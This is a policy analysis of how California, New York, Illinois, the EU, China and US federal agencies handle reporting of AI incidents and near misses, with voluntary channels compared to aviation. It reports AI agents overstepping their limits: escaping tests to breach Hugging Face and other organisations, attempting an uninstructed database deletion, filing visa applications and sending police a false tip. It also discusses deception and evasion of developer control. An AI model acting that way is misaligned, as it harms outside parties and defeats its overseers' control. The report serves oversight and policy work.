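Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't specify whether smaller harms from such a risk would count under the second trigger, but the natural reading is that they would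 not.

The first three triggers all require actual harm. If a thief copies a developer's most capable model, the first trigger applies only once somebody is hurt, when a warning would be late. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs.

That makes it the closest thing in the law to a near-miss clause, but it is very narrow. The agent in the deletion example issued its command openly and a permission check stopped it, so it deceived nobody. If it had instead labelled the command as routine log maintenance to get it past the monitoring software, that would have been deception outside an evaluation. The developer would still have to report it only if it demonstrated a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Erasing a customer database would do far less damage than that. The developer's own staff would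 be the first to judge whether the incident met this threshold, and SB 53, unlike the nuclear rules, provides for no inspectors to check their judgement.

### A short report and a small fine

A developer in California must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

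SB 53 lets the developer amend the report when it learns more but, unlike the American nuclear rules, doesn't require a fuller account later. The state could therefore hear that a model had injured someone and never receive an explanation.

A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no such penalty, so reporting is voluntary for them in practice.

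Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The exemption protects a developer from its competitors, but SB 53 has no safe harbour to prevent the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

SB 53 treats individual reporters better. Frontier developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These updates address hospital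 staff's most common complaint, which was about feedback. But the engineer who found the blocked deletion would probably not qualify for this protection, because the event neither threatened a catastrophe nor broke the law. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The state might also learn of near misses from these summaries, but each developer decides what its assessment covers.

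### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws use California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

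New York and Illinois differ most from California on timing. The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. This is stricter than California's "discovering" because a company can't gain time by insisting that it only suspected an incident. However, the 72 hours would still not begin if a developer never examined its logs and so had no reason to believe an incident had occurred.

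New York's reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer for a penalty. Reporting to the official who can sue is defensible for incidents involving deaths, since aviation's programmes don't offer leniency for accidents either, but it would be a poor arrangement for near misses.

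Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers face no fine for failing to report.

New York's law will be the easiest to strengthen. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident, so it could ask for the causes and corrective actions that the initial report leaves out. This power may be broad enough to cover reports of some near misses too, though a developer might challenge that in court. California's law requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

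Illinois will be the first of the three to require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework don't begin until January 2028. The framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, and the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor could notice that a company has no reliable way to find incidents, although the law doesn't require a search for unreported ones.

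Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on computing power overlooks what an AI system can do once it has tools and autonomy. They note that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from device to device) that adapts as it spreads. If the underlying model fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its developer would not have to report to any of these states. Even above the threshold, the developer of a freely downloadable model often can't see what other people do with it.

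All three states must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents they review, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's first summary may contain very little, even if things have gone wrong.

### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 is the main one for frontier developers.

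Both duties depend on a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the Act. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

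All four describe harm that has happened, so the definition excludes near misses. It is otherwise wider than California's, because it covers a single serious injury even without any loss of control, and serious property damage far below $1 billion.

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

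Article 55 requires reports to the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. As published in July 2025, it gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is much closer to nuclear incident reporting, where a quick notice is followed by a full account, than anything in the American state laws.

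| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | In practice, December 2027 or later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
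| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California |
| Receiver | AI Office | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
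| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect confidential information | As for Article 55 | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each country | $1 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
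| Near misses | No | No | Only some deception of the developer | Only some deception of the developer | Only some deception of the developer |

The EU's maximum fine is much larger. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined 3% of that, or $600 million, which even a very large company would want to avoid.

### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face breach

The breach began on 9 July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found a flaw that let it reach the internet, and the models then entered Hugging Face's working systems.

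OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but the breach injured nobody, so California's first and third reporting triggers didn't apply. The second covers unsupervised cyberattacks only as part of a catastrophic risk, and the damage was far below that scale.

The deception trigger is the hardest to rule out, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously the same as deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could deny that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also cite the exception for evaluations, but that argument is weaker because it had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it.

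California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In late November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the definition. The result would presumably have been the same under New York's and Illinois's laws, which use the same triggers.

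OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Whether EU law required it to do so depends on two disputed questions.

One question is whether the breach was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. But the Commission has issued guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that the breach was reportable, but warns that future breaches may not be. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and a court could decide that it adds a kind of harm that the Act's definition leaves out.

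The other question is whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both positions and predicts that the official's broad reading will lead to legal clashes. That reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent can do as much damage before its release date as after it, but it is harder to support from the text. The Act generally exempts testing before release. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that limit was probably meant for planned trials.

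The dispute matters less for OpenAI than it might for others. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, which explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI had arguably promised to report the breach even if the Act didn't require it to. A developer that hadn't signed would have a stronger case for not reporting.

### What the AI Office did next

The AI Office judged the material OpenAI had disclosed insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the office requested information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

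The timing of the requests is a little unclear. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first formal requests to 29 August, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began, but says that the Commission did not publicly name the recipients. Punto Informatico says that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed advice from a scientific panel that Virkkunen convened on 9 October.

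Several outlets call this an investigation, which is fair as long as the word doesn't suggest an accusation. Requests for information are a preliminary step, and when Hardwareluxx reported on them, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

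The lesson for other developers depends on whether EU law required OpenAI's notice, which is still in legal dispute. If it did, the AI Office was checking a mandatory report that it found insufficient. If not, OpenAI told a regulator more than it had to and then received formal questions. The AI Office would probably have asked anyway, because the breach was public. But a lawyer advising a developer about an incident that nobody else has noticed could reasonably treat the episode as a reason not to report it.

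GovAI identifies another gap in the EU rules, which require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI could therefore file a fully compliant report with the AI Office while its competitors remain exposed to the same fault.

### The federal position in the United States

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. Some older laws apply to particular consequences of an incident, as CNA explained in September:

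- Companies with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are, including by concealing known dangers.

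None of these laws would require a developer to report alarming behaviour noticed in a test and stopped before it affected investors, consumers or personal data.

The threat of prosecution doesn't add much pressure to disclose either. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta doubt that this fits an agent acting on its own. CNA notes that prosecutors could argue the company had recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. That threat might even discourage reporting, since a frank account of what engineers knew beforehand would help prosecutors.

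In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, publicly demanded that companies report and fix security incidents involving AI models, calling this a national security duty and not a voluntary step. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account, Axios did not say how the government would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

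The demand carries no penalty, so it isn't a mandatory tier in the usual sense. A task force can't create a fine by making a statement. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to make a rule under an existing law. Developers may still comply, because the federal government is an important customer and can put pressure on a company in other ways. But that pressure depends on who is in office, and a company's lawyers can't look up what it covers. Federal guidance from the same month more precisely describes incidents in which agents escape human control, but following it is voluntary.

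One of several proposals before Congress is a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would be the first federal law to cover a substantial class of AI near misses. Another Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions against harm. This could reveal incidents, but it would not create an incident reporting system. Both were still proposals when CNA described them in mid-September.

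A federal law could also simplify reporting for developers. California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires equivalent independent audits, and New York would still require copies of the reports. The White House demand, as Axios described it, is too vague to serve as such a standard.

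### China, and rules that reach near misses

China's reporting rules focus on cybersecurity and illegal content. Under national measures in force since November 2025, companies that run networks must report larger cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop any illegal content they find and report it to the authorities. An attack by an AI agent could fall under the cybersecurity measures if it did enough damage, but a blocked attempt probably would not.

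Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to the end of August to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment combines the two in one indicator, so the number with a working system for near misses alone could be much lower.

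Some AI near misses are already reportable under laws that aren't specific to AI. US medical device rules require manufacturers to report some malfunctions even if nobody was harmed, and these rules apply to devices that contain AI. If diagnostic software missed an obvious stroke and a doctor caught the error in time, the software's manufacturer might have to report the error to the FDA within 30 days. The company that trained the general-purpose model inside that software would have no such duty unless it was also the manufacturer.

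## Where AI developers can report voluntarily

None of the new frontier AI laws would require the developer to report the blocked deletion, so any report would be voluntary. By late 2026, the developer could report it to other large developers through an industry group, or to two federal offices. A third channel, which borrows from aviation, was still a draft when its backers last updated their website in September. The engineer who found the attempt could report it through her company's internal channel, and anyone can submit accounts of AI incidents to public databases.

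### An exchange among six developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that large AI developers set up to work on safety. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer has taken part.

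According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), anything a company shares must belong to one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or tampering with them, including who the attackers are and how they work.
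- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

These categories describe information rather than events, so no event obliges a company to file or starts a deadline. The blocked deletion might count as a flaw in how the agent is meant to work, or as evidence about autonomy. But one attempt on one database falls far short of large-scale harm, and a developer that preferred not to report it could easily decide that it didn't fit.

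Only the other members see what a company shares. They may use it for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests, or finding weaknesses in their own systems. This limit is meant to stop a company from using a competitor's disclosures against it. But it will be hard to enforce, because fixing a dangerous fault in an agent often takes the same work as preparing it for sale.

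The Forum has also built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. These may reassure companies about one another, but a private agreement can't stop a regulator or a plaintiff from using what members share. The Forum acknowledges that companies withhold information when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, and it wants clearer legal protection.

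There is little evidence that the companies exchange anything important. The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse, but it gives no examples and no number of reports. The claim may well be true, and a confidential exchange can't publish much detail. But a single yearly total covering all three categories would reveal little confidential information, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether six companies are sharing or one is doing most of it.

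### The Forum's case for keeping near misses voluntary

The Forum published its brief in May 2026 partly because people were using "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Forum uses "information sharing" for a continuing exchange in which all participants contribute and learn, which would include the developer telling the other five companies about the blocked deletion. Incident reporting means notifying a government body of an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the problem, such as by cutting off the agent's access and checking what else it touched.

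The Forum therefore argues that near misses should generally be shared voluntarily, and that broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns against exchanges where taking part can create a legal duty to report, since companies would then share less.

This argument has some merit. Under New York's law, the 72-hour deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A frank conversation with a competitor's engineers could supply that knowledge, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to avoid it.

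However, the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the mandatory reports, so they benefit from narrow triggers. Their argument also holds only if near misses reach the voluntary exchange, and the Forum has published no information that would let outsiders check whether they do.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that require a company to explain what went wrong before it has had time to find out, because the resulting reports will be premature and unreliable. This is a good objection, but it doesn't rule out short deadlines, since the first report can be brief, as it is in nuclear power.

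### SAFE, a proposal from the security industry

On 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the chipmaker Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source security tools. A week later the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed a reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the draft proposal on 4 August. Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write it.

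SAFE would be open to far more organisations than the Forum's exchange. The draft invites AI developers, businesses that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, with government agencies as observers. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three events that members would have to report:

- An AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
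- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The breach of Hugging Face plainly meets the first trigger, whereas lawyers still disagree about whether any law required a report of it. An event that meets a trigger would be reportable even if the operator said its agent thought the target was part of a simulation, because under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." It is less clear whether the blocked deletion should be reported to SAFE, since the agent was working on its own company's servers and exposed nothing. That depends on which near misses the final version includes.

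The deadlines are tighter than California's:

- A member tells affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers should hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.
- Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential first report.
- Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual account, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
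- Within 90 days, it gives an update on what it has fixed.

Members would also keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts, its record of actions, and the permissions and credentials it held. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules for other companies to run on their own systems. The prospect of receiving these tools would give a company a good reason to file.

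Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), he says that breaches get publicity anyway, but nobody publishes the case of an agent that probed a boundary and failed to cross it. He adds that the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent misuses access it shouldn't have had.

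### What SAFE takes from aviation

SAFE's backers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as their model, but they describe it loosely. The Linux Foundation says ASRS analyses and responds to flight accidents, although NASA tells people not to report accidents through it. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, used a flight recorder as an analogy for the software that runs an agent and can monitor everything the agent does. The analogy is apt, but ASRS relies on written accounts, not flight recorders.

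SAFE therefore combines parts of several aviation systems. The confidential first report and the interest in near misses resemble ASRS, the preserved evidence resembles an accident investigation, and the pooled analysis is closer to the airlines' data-sharing programme. One argument for this mixture is that an agent's logs are harder to distort than a manager's recollection. But logs are also much better evidence in a lawsuit than a pilot's unsigned account.

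SAFE lacks the promise that made such candour reasonable in aviation. According to Axios, it has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish's newsletter article *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* makes the same criticism. A private alliance couldn't fix this by rewriting its terms, because only governments can promise that regulators and courts won't use a report.

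Confidentiality under the draft may also be short-lived, because a SAFE member should normally publish an account within 30 days, whereas a pilot who files with NASA never has to publish anything. Publication is useful to everyone else, but it leaves frank admissions in the first report less protected. The exception for legal constraints would let a nervous company delay publication, perhaps indefinitely.

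SAFE's backers are counting on the security industry's habit of sharing warnings to be enough. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and the industry developed this habit in response to attacks by outsiders. A bank that shares the address of a phishing email isn't admitting that its own product is dangerous. Even in that easier case, only a handful of organisations contributed to the US government's exchange.

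### Who has joined

The companies with the most to report are largely missing from the alliance. The founding members listed in Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* include only one of the Forum's six companies, Microsoft, along with SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members when the alliance published the draft in August.

Nobody has explained the absences. The alliance promotes open models as well as open security tools, and at its launch Nvidia criticised closed AI tools that had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mainly closed models, so they may have seen the alliance as a commercial rival as much as a safety project. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, said that the major developers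 need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its task.

Joining the alliance doesn't commit a member to filing reports. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The proposal had many supporters, but there were no reports by which to judge it.

### Reports to the US government

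American companies already had one federal channel for reporting some AI incidents. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook explains what the agency does with the information companies share and what protections apply to it. Because it covers cybersecurity, it suits reports of attacks on a model better than reports of a model's own misbehavior.

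On 16 October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance that deals with misbehaviour directly. Its title is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. National Law Review gives its two main definitions:

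- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or keeps humans in charge. The policies can be explicit or implicit.
- A control near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders, and misuse of physical machinery.

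The blocked deletion fits the second definition well. Nobody told the agent to erase customer records, any sensible reading of its task ruled that out, and only the permission check prevented the loss. If the agent had found a way around the check, the deletion would have been a control incident. The guidance may not cover this case, because the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, and the agent in the example was doing routine work. However, the guidance says that its practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

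### When an attacker gives the instruction

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If the agent had read a file containing an attacker's hidden order to delete the database (a prompt injection), the agencies would treat the deletion attempt as instructed, so it wouldn't be a control incident. The same applies when a model misbehaves on a signal because someone secretly trained it to.

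Excluding attacks makes sense for learning from incidents, because an agent that obeys a forged order has a different fault from one that exceeds its task on its own. Combining the two would make it harder to see how often agents exceed their limits unprompted. Companies can also report attacks through cybersecurity channels.

The boundary will be hard to apply. When the engineer finds the blocked command, she doesn't know whether anything in the agent's files prompted it. A company that would rather not report a control near miss could call it a suspected injection and stop investigating. A blocked injection may also be too minor to count as a cybersecurity incident, and then neither channel would receive a report.

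In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion and a second gap, which is that the guidance is for the organisations that run the agents, though many of the organisations whose systems agents have entered do no AI training. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, and the complaint is a little harsh, since the guidance does tell operators to notify affected parties and share timelines with them. But the executive is right that the victims hold valuable evidence, because their logs record what an agent did and are kept where neither the agent nor its developer could edit them.

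### What the agencies ask for

After meeting any legal duty to report, companies should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. When appropriate, companies should also inform the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

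Under the guidance, companies should also keep records of the actions and tool calls that their controls rejected, to the extent necessary for an investigation. For near misses, this may matter more than the request for reports, because the rejected command is the only trace of the blocked deletion, and without a record of it the developer would have nothing to report.

In American AI, CAISSI comes closest to the role NASA plays in aviation. NIST writes standards and makes measurements, and it can't fine a developer or withdraw a product. The comparison fits the NSA less well, because it is an intelligence agency with its own interest in how to break into computer systems. The White House also took a harder line than the guidance, demanding in the same month that companies report such incidents.

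The document is voluntary guidance, so it can't create a legal safe harbour. National Law Review notes that it doesn't mention legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court, and predicts that its definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If they do, a developer that files a near-miss report will have described its own product in terms that suit a plaintiff. The 2015 cybersecurity law might protect parts of a report, if Congress renews it. But National Law Review also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. That gives developers a modest reason to file, because a company that ignored the practices could look careless after an accident.

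The government is still working out what these reports should contain. NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises a workshop the agency held in May with more than 400 participants. Participants asked for common reporting formats, consistent terms for classifying incidents and better-coordinated sharing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident and have to rely on records from the time. MeriTalk reports that the prompts and outputs investigators need may also contain sensitive information.

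NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and to set up a community where organisations can share lessons. It has given no deadlines. For now, two developers that report the same kind of near miss may describe it so differently that nobody can compare the cases.

### Inside the company, and in public

Employees can report internally. California requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI announced a new employee channel in September 2026. Internal reports are quick, and the people who receive them can change the agent's permissions.

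An AI developer's internal reporting channel resembles the airlines' own reporting programmes, but without the union and regulator representatives who sit on the airlines' committees. The company receives the report and decides whether it matters and whether anyone outside will hear of it. European airlines must pass on voluntary reports that reveal a possible safety risk, but AI developers have no such general duty. Anonymity is also weaker, because an engineer's manager can guess who wrote a report if only three people had access to the logs.

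Anyone can submit a published account to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD's monitor collects news articles. Once a journalist has reported an event, a developer can't keep it out of these public databases by staying silent.

That condition excludes most near misses. Even a database that accepts them can't include those recorded only in private logs that no journalist has seen. Journalists are more likely to cover dramatic events and famous companies, so a rise in entries may reflect more press interest rather than more incidents. The databases are more useful as a check on other channels, because people can ask a developer why it didn't report an incident that appeared in the press.

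They also collect reports of events that developers can't see. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for an AI reporting system like those in healthcare and transport, because many risks depend on context and appear only once people are using a model. A hospital, for example, may be the first to notice that an agent misreads its records, but it couldn't report this through the Forum's exchange or an employee channel.

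### Which of aviation's protections are missing

| Channel | Who may file | What | Timing | Protection for the filer | Who sees the result | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, for comparison | Anyone who sees an aviation hazard | Hazards and near misses | 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Names removed, no use in enforcement, limited waiver of penalties | Everyone, without names | Over 10,000 reports a month |
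| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms | Flaws, threats, capabilities of concern | Continuing exchange | Agreed limits on use, care over trade secrets and antitrust | Other members | Improvements claimed, no counts |
| SAFE (draft) | Developers, users, cloud firms, researchers and others | Unauthorised access, breaches, probing, some near misses | Four business days, then 30 and 90 days | Confidential first report, no safe harbour | SAFE, affected parties, usually the public | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
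| Federal offices | Organisations running highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | After any mandatory report | No safe harbour | CAISSI and the NSA's centre | No public figures |
| Employee channels | Staff | Safety concerns, suspected violations | Any time | Anonymity, some protection from retaliation | The company | Rarely public |
| Public databases | Anyone | Published accounts of incidents | Any time | None | Everyone | Mostly press reports |

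Companies would be the main reporters in the Forum's exchange, SAFE and the federal scheme. ASRS is a poor precedent because it mainly protects individuals. SAFE and the federal agencies are asking companies to be as candid as pilots without offering them the protections pilots have, though companies have more to lose.

De-identification can't protect the Forum's six companies, because there are too few of them for a report's source to stay anonymous. It might work reasonably well in SAFE for the many businesses that use AI agents but don't develop them.

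The engineer has fewer ways to report than her employer, because the federal guidance is written for organisations. ASRS was built for reporters like her, but no independent body invites AI developers' staff to describe near misses, removes their names and passes on the lessons. Whistleblower laws for AI probably wouldn't cover the blocked deletion, so if her company chose to keep it quiet, she could report it outside the company only at her own risk.

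## What AI companies disclosed in 2026, and what prompted them

The voluntary channels publish too little to show whether rival developers use them, so developers' public disclosures in 2026 are better evidence. Between July and October, by TechRadar's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents during training or testing. OpenAI and Anthropic published their main accounts on their own websites and chose the form and timing themselves.

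### From the event to the announcement

The table dates the main cases. Where the affected party was itself a government body, one notice served both purposes.

| Event | Company discovers it | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure | What came before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | EU AI Office, date unclear | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July | The victim's own announcement |
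| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal, early July or before | About a month before notice | 84 days after the breach | Same notice | By 24 September | OpenAI's notice to Australia |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, with one not yet reached on 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| An Anthropic model gets into other outside systems, January | August | By September | Unclear | September | The same search, extended |
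| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Unclear | By October | Same notice | October | Anthropic's notice to the government |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false homicide tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Same notice, and the White House | 9 October | Anthropic's notice to the police |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies, May | Probably July | Unclear | Unclear | About September | A journalist's question |
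| Unauthorised actions by Meta's agents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By October | Unclear |

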